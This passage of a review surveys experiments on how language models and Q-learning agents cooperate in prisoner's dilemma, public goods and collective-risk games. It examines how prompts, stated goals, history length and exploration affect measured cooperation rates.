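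The contents of the history seem to matter more than its length. Cooperation largely recovered when Liu and colleagues replaced the real record with an invented one of the same length in which everyone had cooperated. With an 80-round history, a single defection stays in the prompt for 80 rounds and the model can keep responding to it, whereas a two-round history no longer contains any defection once both players have cooperated for two rounds.

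Unlike multiplying the payoffs, changing the history gives the player different information, so a sensible player might well act differently. People also sometimes cooperate less when they can see a very long record. A fall in cooperation is therefore not necessarily a mistake, but it means a rate measured over a short history may not hold in a long interaction.

Training affects how much a longer history of play changes models' cooperation. *COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven open model families at three stages: the pretrained model, which has only learned to predict text, the same model after training on example answers, and the model after training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played for 200 rounds and saw either the last two rounds or the last 40. Across six games, the longer history lowered average cooperation by about 1 percentage point in the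 pretrained models, 8 points after training on example answers and 11 after training on preferences or rewards. In five of the seven families, the pretrained model cooperated more with the longer history. Tests of a pretrained model are therefore not a reliable guide to how the finished chatbot will behave.

### Recognising the game

Most people in an experiment have never studied the prisoner's dilemma, but a language model has probably been trained on many explanations of it. Its choice may repeat what those texts recommend instead of responding to the payoffs. This could lower the cooperation rate, because textbooks explain that defection is dominant, or raise it, because popular accounts praise tit-for-tat, the strategy that won Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments.

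Experimenters try to disguise the game, with mixed success. Affonso used letters for the options, and Gao and Raffo used the colours blue and yellow. Han and colleagues also used plain labels, but kept the story of a criminal interrogation, which many readers would recognise. The prompt in Affonso's study asked the models only to choose between two letters, but even so they often wrote about whether to "defect". The payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 may have revealed the game, since many textbooks use them.

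Hiding the game's name tests the effect of familiarity only if the experimenter also runs the game with the name. Gao and Raffo ran only the disguised version, so they can't tell whether the disguise made a difference. Ye and colleagues used the name in one of their three descriptions, but they also changed the rest of the wording. As a result, the 19-point difference for GPT-5.2 could come from the name, the moral language or the remark about safety.

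A better test would vary the story and the payoffs independently. Some trials would use the familiar prisoner story and others a new one, perhaps about two farms sharing a pump, with unusual numbers. In half of the trials with each story, the payoffs would form a real dilemma. In the other half, cooperating would earn a player more whatever the partner did: 3 points each if both cooperate, 2 for a lone defector, 1 for a lone cooperator and nothing if both defect. A model that responds to the payoffs and aims to maximise its points should always cooperate in the second kind of game. If it still defects there with the prisoner story but not with the pump story, it is probably relying on what it learned about the prisoner's dilemma in training.

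## What language models' contributions respond to

Experimenters can test a model's contributions much as they test a person's, by changing only who benefits or what a contribution costs. The simplest test removes any benefit to others, as the games with computer partners did in studies of people.

### Paying when there is nothing to gain

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, ran this test on five models in a collective-risk game, which is a public goods game with a threshold. Six copies of a model each start with 40 units and contribute 0, 2 or 4 of them to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120 units, all six keep their remaining units. Otherwise, they lose those units with probability p.

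If everyone pays 2 in every round, the pool reaches 120 and each player keeps 20 units for certain. If nobody pays, each player keeps 40 units with probability 1 − p, or 40(1 − p) on average. Reaching the target is therefore better for the group when 20 > 40(1 − p), which means p > 1/2.

When p is zero, contributions protect nothing and every unit paid is lost. Neither altruism nor fear of risk gives a player a reason to pay. Inequality aversion doesn't either, at least in Fehr and Schmidt's formula. If the other five pay 20 each, one more unit costs a player 1 and narrows her lead by 1. The narrower lead is worth β to her, and β is below 1, so paying leaves her worse off. But a player who follows a norm of paying her share might still pay, just as some people may match computers out of habit.

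The basic prompt called the pool a "climate account", said that the group "must" reach the target, and twice hinted at an equal split. It did not state the player's goal. A neutral version replaced the loaded words but kept the hints. A third version added an opening paragraph, which included the sentence "The only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff." These are the average payments at zero risk, out of 40 units:

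| Model | Basic prompt | Neutral wording | Neutral wording and own-payoff goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

With the basic prompt, four of the five models contributed about as much at zero risk as at any other risk level. The loaded words explained little of this, but stating the goal nearly eliminated Haiku's and Gemini's contributions. Grok still contributed more than 90% of its units. The hints about an equal split did not cause the contributions either. In games with some risk, no model contributed significantly less without the hints, and Qwen's average contribution rose from 18.4 to 34.8 units.

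The size of the risk had little effect on most models' contributions. With the basic prompt, every model except Grok contributed about 20 units whether the risk was 10% or 90%. With the own-payoff goal, Haiku and Gemini still contributed about 20 at a risk of 10%, even though keeping everything would have left them with 36 on average. Only GPT-5.6 Luna raised its contribution from 7.7 at 10% to its full share (20.1) at 90%. Contributing at low risk is not necessarily a mistake, because a very cautious player might prefer a certain 20 units to a 90% chance of 40. People responded more to the risk in the original experiment with these rules, where groups reached the target in half of the games at a risk of 90% and in none at 10%.

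The result may extend to the ordinary public goods game. Huynh and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who found that models' contributions can stay the same even when the public good returns nothing.

Payments can also become useless partway through a game. Huynh and colleagues put one model in a group with five scripted partners, without telling it that they were scripted. If the partners always pay 4, the pool reaches 120 by the end of the sixth round, and any later payment is wasted. If they never pay, the model might reasonably pay at first in the hope that they will join in. But after six or seven rounds, the group could no longer reach the target even if everyone paid the maximum. The models paid these average amounts after the outcome was settled:

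| Model | Target out of reach | Target already reached |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 8.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 11.1 | 16.2 |

Some of these payments may be due to arithmetic errors, because the prompt listed every past payment but not the total. Haiku could work out the total from the list, though. In games between copies of Haiku, 89% of players paid nothing in the last round if the pool already held 120, compared with 12% if it did not.

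### Right answers and unchanged play

The models also answered all 3,600 comprehension questions about the rules correctly, but every answer was a fact stated in the prompt, such as the size of the endowment.

In a harder question, the model had to say whether it would end up with more cash on average by paying 2 in every round and reaching the target or by paying nothing and missing it. The correct answer is paying nothing when the risk is 10%, neither when it is 50%, and paying when it is 90%.

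| Model | Correct answers | Units paid at 10% risk | Units paid at 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 20.2 | 21.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 99% | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 84% | 20.0 | 19.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 33% | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46% | 32.8 | 34.4 |

When the risk changed, Haiku, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna changed their answers but not their contributions. Qwen always answered that contributing nothing would earn more, but still contributed 18 units.

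A person who answers such a question correctly and still pays has probably at least considered what paying costs her. This inference is weaker for a model because the experimenters asked each question in a separate call and did not include the answer in the game. The model may therefore not have made the same comparison when it chose its payment. The decision prompt also asked only for the decision, which may have discouraged calculation. An experimenter could check this by asking for the comparison and the payment in the same reply.

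The comparison also doesn't rule out risk aversion, since a player who dislikes risk could answer the question correctly and still contribute. Risk aversion couldn't explain contributions when the risk was zero, but the question was not asked in that condition.

### What counts as a mistake

Experimenters can identify confusion in people because they pay participants, most of whom want the money. A model is not paid, so if the prompt does not state a goal either, the model has no fixed preference that its choice could fail to express. Haiku may have contributed 20.9 units at zero risk because the prompt said that the group "must" reach the target, and acting on that word is reasonable for a program that follows instructions.

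When the prompt says that only the player's own cash matters, paying anything at zero risk is a mistake by that standard. Grok's payment of 36.7 units is the closest parallel to human confusion in this experiment. The result doesn't show whether Grok misread the payoffs or failed to act on the stated goal. Asking Grok which payment would leave it with the most cash at zero risk would help to separate these explanations.

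Training may give models lasting tendencies that work much like preferences. GPT-5.6 Luna's behaviour fits this fairly well, since it paid almost nothing at zero risk under all three prompts. Haiku's behaviour does not fit, because one added paragraph cut its payment by 17.7 units. By contrast, a person who reads that only money matters to her may still care about her groupmates.

Huynh and colleagues tested only one wording of the goal, and only in games between copies of the same model. No prompt told the models to maximise the group's total earnings, so Haiku may have stopped paying because the goal was selfish, or because any explicit goal would have led it to compare outcomes. Zero risk would be a good condition for testing this, since paying nothing is then best for the group too. If Haiku also stopped paying when told to maximise the group's earnings, selfishness would not be the explanation.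 The study covered only five models, with ten games in each condition and prompts only in English.

### Do reasoning models free-ride more?

Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares them with other models in a 15-round public goods game. Seven copies of a model each received 20 tokens per round and chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and one whose members could not. The experimenters multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally among its members, so the MPCR was 0.23 if all seven copies joined the same group.

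| Model | Reasoning model | Average contribution | Gave 5 tokens or fewer | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 14.9 | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 14.3 | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | No | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | Yes | 12.6 | 30% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Yes | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | Yes | 9.3 | 7% | 0.22 |
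| o1-preview | Yes | 9.2 | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | Yes | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |

Every reasoning model contributed less on average than every non-reasoning model. However, o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning effort. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort each come from a single run, and all of these models date from early 2025 or before.

In a broader comparison, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, had 41 open models play six cooperation games and found no clear difference between reasoning variants and other models. On a scale from 0 (the best outcome for everyone) to 1 (selfish play), they estimated that reasoning variants were 0.02 closer to selfish play. The 95% interval ran from 0.07 closer to the best outcome for everyone to 0.11 closer to selfish play, so a moderate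 effect remains possible.

If reasoning models do free-ride more, they may have less of whatever leads other models to benefit the group. Or they may treat their own payoff as the goal when the prompt does not give one, and be better at maximising it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately left the goal out of their prompts.

The models' written explanations give some support to the assumed goal. In one example, o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. Llama also mentioned its own payoff, but wrote that higher contributions could raise it. With all seven copies in one group, a player who gives 20 tokens loses about 15 net, so Llama would have needed about 15 reward tokens from the others to break even. It also mentioned that contributing might influence rewards, so its explanation may reflect either a strategy for earning them or a misreading of the payoffs.

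Other reasons that models give for their choices are consistent with a difference in concern for the group. Copies of models whose cooperation grew over time gave cooperative arguments 63 percentage points more often than copies whose cooperation collapsed. But a model's stated reason may not have produced its choice, and a model that assumes a selfish goal would also have little cause to mention the group.

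Stating the goal would separate the two readings:

| Stated goal | Reasoning reduces concern for others | Reasoning improves pursuit of the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | Reasoning models give less | Reasoning models give less if they assume a selfish goal |
| Own payoff | Little difference, since all models should keep their tokens | Reasoning models give less, because others make more mistakes |
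| Group's total payoff | Reasoning models still give less | Reasoning models give at least as much |

If reasoning models free-ride because they assume a selfish goal, a sentence in the prompt might be enough to make them cooperate.

### Punishment, returns and the last round

People who played the original version of the game with two groups gave 1.66 punishments for every reward. Every model rewarded more often than it punished. Favoring rewards is a surprising way to discourage free riding, because a token spent on a reward gives the recipient only one token, while a token spent on punishment takes away three.

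The low punishment rates are hard to interpret, though, because the four models without special reasoning training had hardly any free riders to punish. No copy of these models gave 5 tokens or fewer. Adding a scripted free rider to each group would show whether the models tolerate one. The experiment also cannot show how much the threat of punishment raised contributions, because the models chose which group to join. At medium effort, o3-mini always chose the group with sanctions and still gave only 11.1 tokens.

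Kumar and colleagues compared the same game with and without sanctions. Two groups of five took units from a common stock, and in one version players could pay to penalise members of their own group. Such penalties usually make people take less. With sanctions, however, the models ended up about 0.05 further from the social optimum on a scale from 0 to 1. Players could not penalise the other group, which may have weakened the threat.

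Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested punishment in the ordinary public goods game, with groups of four and an MPCR of 0.4. The models were versions of Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Teo describes punishment as inert in these groups and reports that the models punished some contributors.

There is less evidence on how models respond to the MPCR. Huang and colleagues' finding suggests that some contributions do not depend on it at all. A clearer test would be to tell models to maximise their own payoff and set the MPCR at 0, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2. A model that understood the payoffs and followed the instruction would give nothing in the first three games and everything in the last, whereas one that gave half out of habit would do so in all four.

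Models respond to other players. In the games with scripted partners, the partners' behaviour explained 69% to 92% of the variation in payments for every model except Grok, while the risk explained at most 5%. When all five partners always paid 4, GPT-5.6 Luna paid only 4.5 units in the whole game.

Teo also compared games with a known last round to games with a stated chance of another round. The largest chat model gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the end was uncertain, as theory predicts for self-interested players. The smaller models' contributions did not respond to the difference. The comparison does not show whether models cooperate more as the chance of another round rises.

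Even when the prompt pointed out the last round, the largest model kept giving its usual amount at all but one temperature setting. Teo concludes that the model had learned to associate open-ended games with cooperation but did not reason backward from the end. Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, however, never cooperated in the last round of Affonso's games.

Stopping in the last round does not prove strategic reasoning either. In the collective-risk game, Qwen3-235B usually paid 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. After nine such payments it has 22 units left. If its five partners always pay 2 and there is a 90% risk of losing what remains when the group misses its target, paying 2 more guarantees it 20 units, while paying nothing leaves it with 2.2 on average. It still paid nothing in the last round of almost every game with such partners, and copies of the model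 playing together reached the target in only 2 of 110 games.

### Similar averages from different behaviour

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) repeated a large human experiment with language models. Each player chose one move against all her neighbours in a network. She earned 7 points from each neighbour if both cooperated, 10 if she alone defected, and nothing otherwise. This differs slightly from a standard prisoner's dilemma, because a player facing a defector earned nothing whichever move she chose.

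The experimenters tried nine open models and used the one whose average cooperation came closest to people's, a version of Llama 4. In the regular network, everyone had four neighbours. In the uneven one, players had between 2 and 16. The spread in the table is the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates, in percentage points:

| Network | Average, people | Average, model | Spread, people | Spread, model |
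|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular, same neighbours | 36.8% | 29.1% | 17.0 | 6.9 |
| Uneven, same neighbours | 40.5% | 31.4% | 15.8 | 14.8 |
| Regular, changing neighbours | 29.2% | 23.8% | 20.9 | 4.7 |
| Uneven, changing neighbours | 32.2% | 36.1% | 20.9 | 8.9 |

The model's averages are fairly close to people's, but this is less impressive because the experimenters chose the model for that closeness. In three of the four conditions, the model's copies differed from one another much less than people did. The exception was the uneven network with fixed neighbours, perhaps because copies with 2 neighbours faced a different situation from copies with 16. Drawing each copy's temperature at random did not increase the differences between copies in the regular network. The model also responded differently from people to its neighbours' earlier moves.

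Experimenters had used the people in this network to study how cooperation spreads. A simulation that gets the average right but leaves out the most and least cooperative individuals could wrongly predict the effect of, say, removing a few defectors.

Similar conditional cooperation can also be misleading, because a model that matches people on this measure may still behave differently in a repeated game. Teo used the strategy method and found that the largest Qwen model gave 0.47 to 0.70 tokens more for each extra token the others gave, close to the 0.5 to 0.7 that Teo cites for people. But in the repeated game, people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' contributions rose slightly, on average, at every model size.

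Teo takes this as evidence that the models do not update their expectations during a game, but the slope alone does not show that. Suppose a model gives 5 tokens plus 0.55 for every token the others give on average. If copies of it play together, their contributions will settle at 5/(1 − 0.55), or about 11 tokens, and will not decline if they start there. The average student in Zurich had a similar slope but gave only about 1 token when the others gave nothing, so contributions there headed towards 1.7 tokens. To tell whether a model is updating, a researcher needs to know what it gives when the others give nothing.

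Measuring a model's expectations can also change its contributions. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, had four small models play 20 rounds of a public goods game with 10 tokens per round. In some games, the researchers asked each player after every round what others typically gave and what people ought to give, and included the answers in later prompts. This raised average contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 tokens, although the payoffs were the same.

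Letting the players talk before they contributed had no consistent further effect on the average contribution, but it brought their expectations closer together. By the last three rounds, the standard deviation of what players called a typical contribution was 0.10 tokens with discussion and 0.32 without it. Two groups can therefore contribute similar amounts while differing greatly in how closely their members agree. Muralidharan and colleagues also gave each player a random tendency to cooperate in its prompt, so the overall level of giving partly reflects those instructions.

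### Predicting how teams of models perform

Kumar and colleagues tested whether behaviour in games predicts how well models work together. They used the same 41 models to staff teams that analysed a dataset and wrote a scientific report while sharing a budget. Another language model scored the reports from 0 to 1 for accuracy, quality and completeness. The table shows how much the predicted score changes when a model scores one standard deviation higher on a game measure, with model size, general ability and the other games held constant:

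| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives more to its own group in a public goods game | −0.05 | +0.15 | −0.27 |
| Makes more effort when the lowest effort sets everyone's payoff | +0.02 | −0.04 | −0.10 |
| Takes more shared resources to improve its own work | −0.02 | −0.16 | −0.23 |
| Takes more from a common stock, without sanctions | −0.07 | +0.65 | +0.04 (unclear) |
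| Takes more from a common stock, with sanctions | +0.02 | −0.52 | +0.31 |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that cooperative profiles predict team performance and could help people screen models quickly. Running all six games took 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for one scientific task. But their results do not support choosing the model that contributes the most. Although higher contributions in the public goods game went with better-rated writing, they also went with less accurate and much less complete reports.

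The individual estimates are also unreliable. Taking more from a common stock has a large positive association with quality in one version of the game and a large negative one in the other. This often happens when two measures are so closely related that a regression can't separate their effects. The analysis covers 3,473 combinations of model and task conditions, but each model has only one set of game scores, so there are only 41 models to compare. The prediction equation has no term for other lasting differences between models, which probably makes its intervals too narrow. A stronger test would estimate the relationship in some model families and use it to predict the performance of others.

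All of these teams consisted of copies of one model, and mixed teams can behave quite differently. In the collective-risk game, groups of six Gemini copies never missed the target. When Huynh and colleagues replaced one copy with Qwen3-235B, the group reached it in only 11 of 30 games, because Gemini contributes exactly its share, which leaves no surplus to make up for a missed contribution. Groups of Haiku coped with the same replacement. Haiku usually contributes slightly more than its share, which wastes units when every player is Haiku but gives a mixed group some margin.

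## Cooperation rates of reinforcement-learning agents

Reinforcement-learning agents always have a stated goal, whereas language models often play these games without one. The designer specifies a reward and programs the agent to maximize it, so researchers can look up the agent's objective in its code rather than infer it from behaviour, as they must with people.

The agent learns by trial and error. Much of this research uses Q-learning, in which the program keeps a table of estimates of the long-run reward from each move in each situation. After every round, it updates the entry for the move it made:

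new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (reward + δ × best estimate in the next situation).

The learning rate α sets how much the latest result changes the agent's estimate of a move's value. The discount factor δ sets how much later rewards count and plays the same role as the continuation probability in experiments with people. The agent usually makes the move with the highest estimate but sometimes explores by choosing at random. Payoff-based learning in people is a looser version of the same process.

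If an agent's reward is its own payoff, the agent has no concern for others, and its cooperation rate measures only the behavior it learned.

Designers can also build concern for others into the reward. Suppose the payoffs are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and the reward is the agent's own payoff plus w times its partner's. Against a cooperator, the agent gets 3 + 3w by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so it does better by cooperating if w is above 2/3. Against a defector, w only has to be above 1/4. With w = 0.7, cooperation is the dominant strategy, and a low cooperation rate would mean the agent had failed to learn it.

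A designer can also raise cooperation without training agents to value each other's rewards. In *Inducing Cooperative behaviour in Sequential-Social dilemmas through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Badjatiya, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) added a training term that encourages an agent to stick to the status quo instead of repeatedly changing its policy. Their agents learned to cooperate in several social dilemmas.

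### Exploration counted as cooperation

Random choices raise the cooperation rate of a defecting agent, just as mistakes raise the contributions of selfish people. An agent that has learned to always defect, but picks between the two moves at random 10% of the time, cooperates in 5% of rounds because half of its random picks are cooperation.

Papers differ in how they define the exploration rate. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, define it as the chance that an agent picks its move at random. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, define it as the chance that an agent makes the move with the lower estimate, so a defector with a rate of 10% would cooperate in 10% of rounds.

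### Cooperation without memory

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, found that two agents can cooperate most of the time even when neither can remember the last round. Without that memory, an agent can't punish a defection, so its partner always earns more by defecting.

They attribute this to how the agents update their estimates. While both cooperate, each estimates the value of cooperation at about 3. When one of them explores, it gets 5 from defecting and switches. Its partner now gets nothing from cooperating and soon switches too. Defection then yields only 1, so the estimate for defection falls. The agents rarely try cooperation during this period, so their estimates for it stay close to 3. Cooperation soon has the higher estimate again, and if both return to it at about the same time, it yields 3 and the cycle restarts.

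The agents explore independently, but their estimates move together because each agent's reward depends on both agents' moves. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. If the agents update their estimates for cooperating and defecting at the same speed, including for the move they did not make, the coupling disappears and they learn to defect. The cooperation therefore came from outdated estimates, even though it increased both agents' rewards.

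### Cooperation with one round of memory

An agent that remembers the last round can respond differently to each of its four possible outcomes, which gives it 16 possible strategies. Only three of these can be in equilibrium with themselves: always defecting, grim, and win-stay-lose-shift. Here, grim cooperates only if both players cooperated in the last round. Win-stay-lose-shift cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round, so after a single defection both players defect once and then cooperate again.

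This punishment lasts only one round. A player who defects gains T − R now and loses R − P in the next round, so win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium only if

δ > (T − R)/(R − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, win-stay, lose-shift would need a δ above 1, which is impossible, whereas grim needs only 0.5. If the payoff for mutual cooperation (R) is 4 instead of 3, win-stay, lose-shift needs a δ above 1/3.

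Bertrand and colleagues proved that Q-learners can get from always defecting to win-stay, lose-shift if their initial estimates are optimistic enough. Suppose R is 4 and δ is 0.6, and both agents start by defecting:

1. Mutual defection is worth 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 in the long run. If the agents start with an estimate of 4 for cooperating after mutual defection, the estimate for defecting eventually falls below it, and they try cooperating.
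2. They still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between the two. Defecting after mutual cooperation is then worth about 5.3. If their initial estimate for cooperating there was 7, they eventually switch to that as well.
3. They now cooperate in every round, which is worth 4/(1 − 0.6) = 10. This is better than they expected, so they continue.

The proof assumes that both agents use the same table, so they always change strategy in the same round. Two firms that trained their pricing programs separately would not share a table. The proof also covers agents that explore a little, and Bertrand and colleagues saw similar cooperation in experiments with neural networks.

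In many simulations, exploration falls to zero, which can leave the agents stuck in a pattern they would have abandoned if they had kept experimenting. Meylahn and Schäfer cite Abada and Lambin, who attribute much of the apparent cooperation between pricing algorithms to this effect. Meylahn and Schäfer therefore kept exploration constant and, because their agents never settled on one strategy, measured the share of time the agents spent in each.

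They predicted that agents would spend more time in whichever equilibrium random fluctuations were less likely to upset. In win-stay, lose-shift, a defection costs an agent δ(R − P) − (T − R) overall. Under mutual defection, cooperating costs it P − S. When exploration is rare, cooperation should therefore dominate if

δ(R − P) − (T − R) > P − S.

With payoffs of 5, 4, 1 and 0, this requires a δ above 2/3, twice the equilibrium threshold. If the agents choose at random 10% of the time, the requirement rises to about 0.85. The requirement depends on the sucker's payoff, as the risk-dominance threshold for people does.

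Meylahn and Schäfer tested the full formula on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning settings, running each for 200 million rounds from ten starting points. They scored its predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and always giving the same answer earns at most 0.5. The formula scored about 0.95 at predicting whether mutual defection would fill most rounds, but only 0.6 to 0.7 at predicting whether mutual cooperation would. Between these two outcomes, one agent often cooperated while the other defected.

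### Algorithms and people in the same games

Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, compared Q-learners with people, using Dal Bó and Fréchette's payoffs of T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12. They combined earlier human data with new experiments on 240 people. For each game, they also trained 1,000 pairs of agents with one round of memory until neither agent had changed its strategy for 100 million rounds, or for at most a billion rounds. They then switched off exploration and learning and recorded another 1,000 rounds. These are the cooperation rates over all rounds:

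| δ | People, R = 32 | Agents, R = 32 | People, R = 40 | Agents, R = 40 | People, R = 48 | Agents, R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 8% | 0% | 21% | 0% | 45% | 3% |
| 0.75 | 19% | 0% | 60% | 0.4% | 68% | 31% |
| 0.90 | 36% | 9% | 80% | 39% | 89% | 66% |
| 0.95 | 52% | 38% | 83% | 55% | 88% | 60% |

People and agents both generally cooperated more as δ and R rose. People cooperated more than the agents in all twelve games, significantly more in eight. But the human rates include rounds in which people were still learning, while the agents' rates were measured only after training. People also came to the games with a lifetime of experience in cooperating.

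The agents' cooperation rates depend on how much they explored. In the main runs, each agent was expected to try each move in each situation about 20 times through random exploration. When Kasberger and colleagues raised this to 1,000, cooperation at δ = 0.95 rose from 55% to 85% with R = 40, and from 60% to 91% with R = 48, both slightly above the human rates. With R = 32, cooperation fell from 38% to 8%. The agents had the same objective throughout, so these changes of about 30 points reflect only how they learned.

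The fall in cooperation at R = 32 makes sense because win-stay, lose-shift can't be an equilibrium there, although Kasberger and colleagues describe it as one. A player who defects gains 18 points at once and loses only 7 in the next round. That leaves grim as the only cooperative equilibrium for agents with this memory, and exploration easily disrupts it.

The agents' strategies also differed from those of people, who mostly used tit-for-tat and grim. With R = 48 and a δ of at least 0.9, the agents' most common strategy in the main runs was to cooperate only if both players had defected in the last round, which Bertrand and colleagues call lose-shift. Two agents that use it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so their cooperation rate is 50%. Lose-shift became so common at δ = 0.95 that it helped lower the average cooperation rate below that at δ = 0.9.

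### When cooperation takes many moves

In a prisoner's dilemma, an agent can cooperate perfectly on its first try, with a single move, but sharing a fishery takes many moves and some skill. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) therefore applies the words "cooperate" and "defect" to policies, the rules by which agents choose all their moves.

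In the Gathering game, two agents move around a grid and earn 1 point for each apple they collect. Apples grow back after a delay. Each agent can also fire a beam, and an agent that is hit twice is out of the game for a while. Firing earns no points, but it can leave the shooter alone with the apples. In the Wolfpack game, two wolves chase prey, and each can earn more if the other is nearby when the prey is caught.

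Researchers classify policies by a measure such as how often an agent fires. Policies below one threshold count as cooperative, those above a higher threshold count as defecting, and the rest stay unclassified. In practice, Leibo and colleagues took their cooperative Gathering policies from agents trained where apples were plentiful or hits removed a player only briefly, and their defecting policies from agents trained where apples were scarce and removal lasted longer.

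They then had these policies play each other and averaged the scores. For example, two peaceful agents might collect 30 apples each, and two aggressive agents 20 each. When an aggressive agent meets a peaceful one, they might collect 40 and 10. This gives R = 30, P = 20, T = 40 and S = 10. The game counts as a sequential social dilemma if R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and at least one of T > R and P > S holds. This example meets all the conditions, so it is also a prisoner's dilemma. The definition is broader than Dawes's because it requires only one of the last two inequalities, and so allows games in which defection is not dominant.

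The payoff check matters because a policy that looks aggressive may not harm anyone. But the check covers only the policies that researchers trained. A policy they didn't train might earn more against both types and change what kind of game it is.

*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides a newer and faster set of sequential dilemmas and checks them with Schelling diagrams. These diagrams show how much cooperators and defectors each earn as the number of other players who cooperate changes, the comparison in Dawes's definition.

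Measures such as firing rates can mislead because agents differ in skill. In Gathering, agents with larger neural networks fired more. Leibo and colleagues explain that hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than collecting apples, so an agent with a small network may fire less because it can't aim. In Wolfpack, hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone, and agents with larger networks cooperated more. More patient agents (those with a higher δ) defected more in both games, although a higher δ usually increases cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In Gathering, this is probably because the benefit of removing a rival comes only later.

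The amount of a resource left unharvested is also an ambiguous measure of restraint. An agent may leave half the fish in a lake because it has learned to let them breed, or because it is bad at finding them. To tell these apart, a researcher could put the agent alone in a lake where every fish it catches is replaced. A restrained agent that understood the change would catch more than before, while an unskilled one would not. An agent that had learned a fixed habit of taking half would not catch more either, so the researcher might need to give it some training in the new lake.

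### Separating strategy from failure to learn

Since researchers know an agent's reward, they can check whether it has learned the best response by holding its partner's policy fixed and finding the policy that earns the most against it. Two lose-shift agents with R = 48 alternate between earning 48 and 25 points each, an average of 36.5. An agent that always defected against a lose-shift partner would alternate between 50 and 25, an average of 37.5. The lose-shift agents have therefore failed to learn the best response, although they earn only 1 point less per round. Two win-stay, lose-shift agents are playing the best response to each other at δ = 0.95, because an agent that defected would gain 2 points and then lose about 22.

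Larger games have too many policies to search them all, but researchers can train a new agent against the frozen one. If the new agent earns more, the old policy was not a best response. If it doesn't, the result is weaker evidence that the old policy was a best response, because the new agent may also have failed to learn a better one.

Failure to learn can also lower cooperation. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) notes that agents maximising their own reward rarely find the cooperative equilibria of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If two agents always defect, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so they pass a best-response test even though both could earn more in another equilibrium. Starting new agents from a cooperative strategy would show whether they can sustain cooperation.

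Testing agents with unfamiliar partners shows whether their cooperation depends on habits they developed with a particular partner. Guo and colleagues describe Melting Pot, an earlier set of environments for such tests. Kasberger and colleagues instead rematched agents within groups of ten during training. Lose-shift disappeared, grim became the main cooperative strategy, and cooperation stayed below 10% except at δ = 0.95 with R = 40 or 48. These agents also trained for longer, so rematching may not explain the whole change. An agent that cooperates less with a new partner has not necessarily learned poorly, because the best response to one partner can be a bad response to another.

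Researchers can also train agents for longer and from different starting points. Meylahn and Schäfer accepted a setting only if the share of time spent on each strategy differed by less than 5 percentage points across all ten starting points. When agents learned slowly and explored little, even 200 million rounds were not enough. Agents have to keep exploring during the extra training, because an agent that no longer tries other moves can't discover that one of them is better.

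Finally, researchers can switch exploration off and record what the agents do on purpose. The effect depends on the strategy they have learned. These are the cooperation rates when both agents use the same strategy and choose at random 10% of the time, and when they stop exploring after a round of mutual cooperation:

| Strategy of both agents | Exploration on | Exploration off |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 5% | 0% |
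| Grim | 7% | 100% |
| Lose-shift | 48% | 50% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 86% | 100% |

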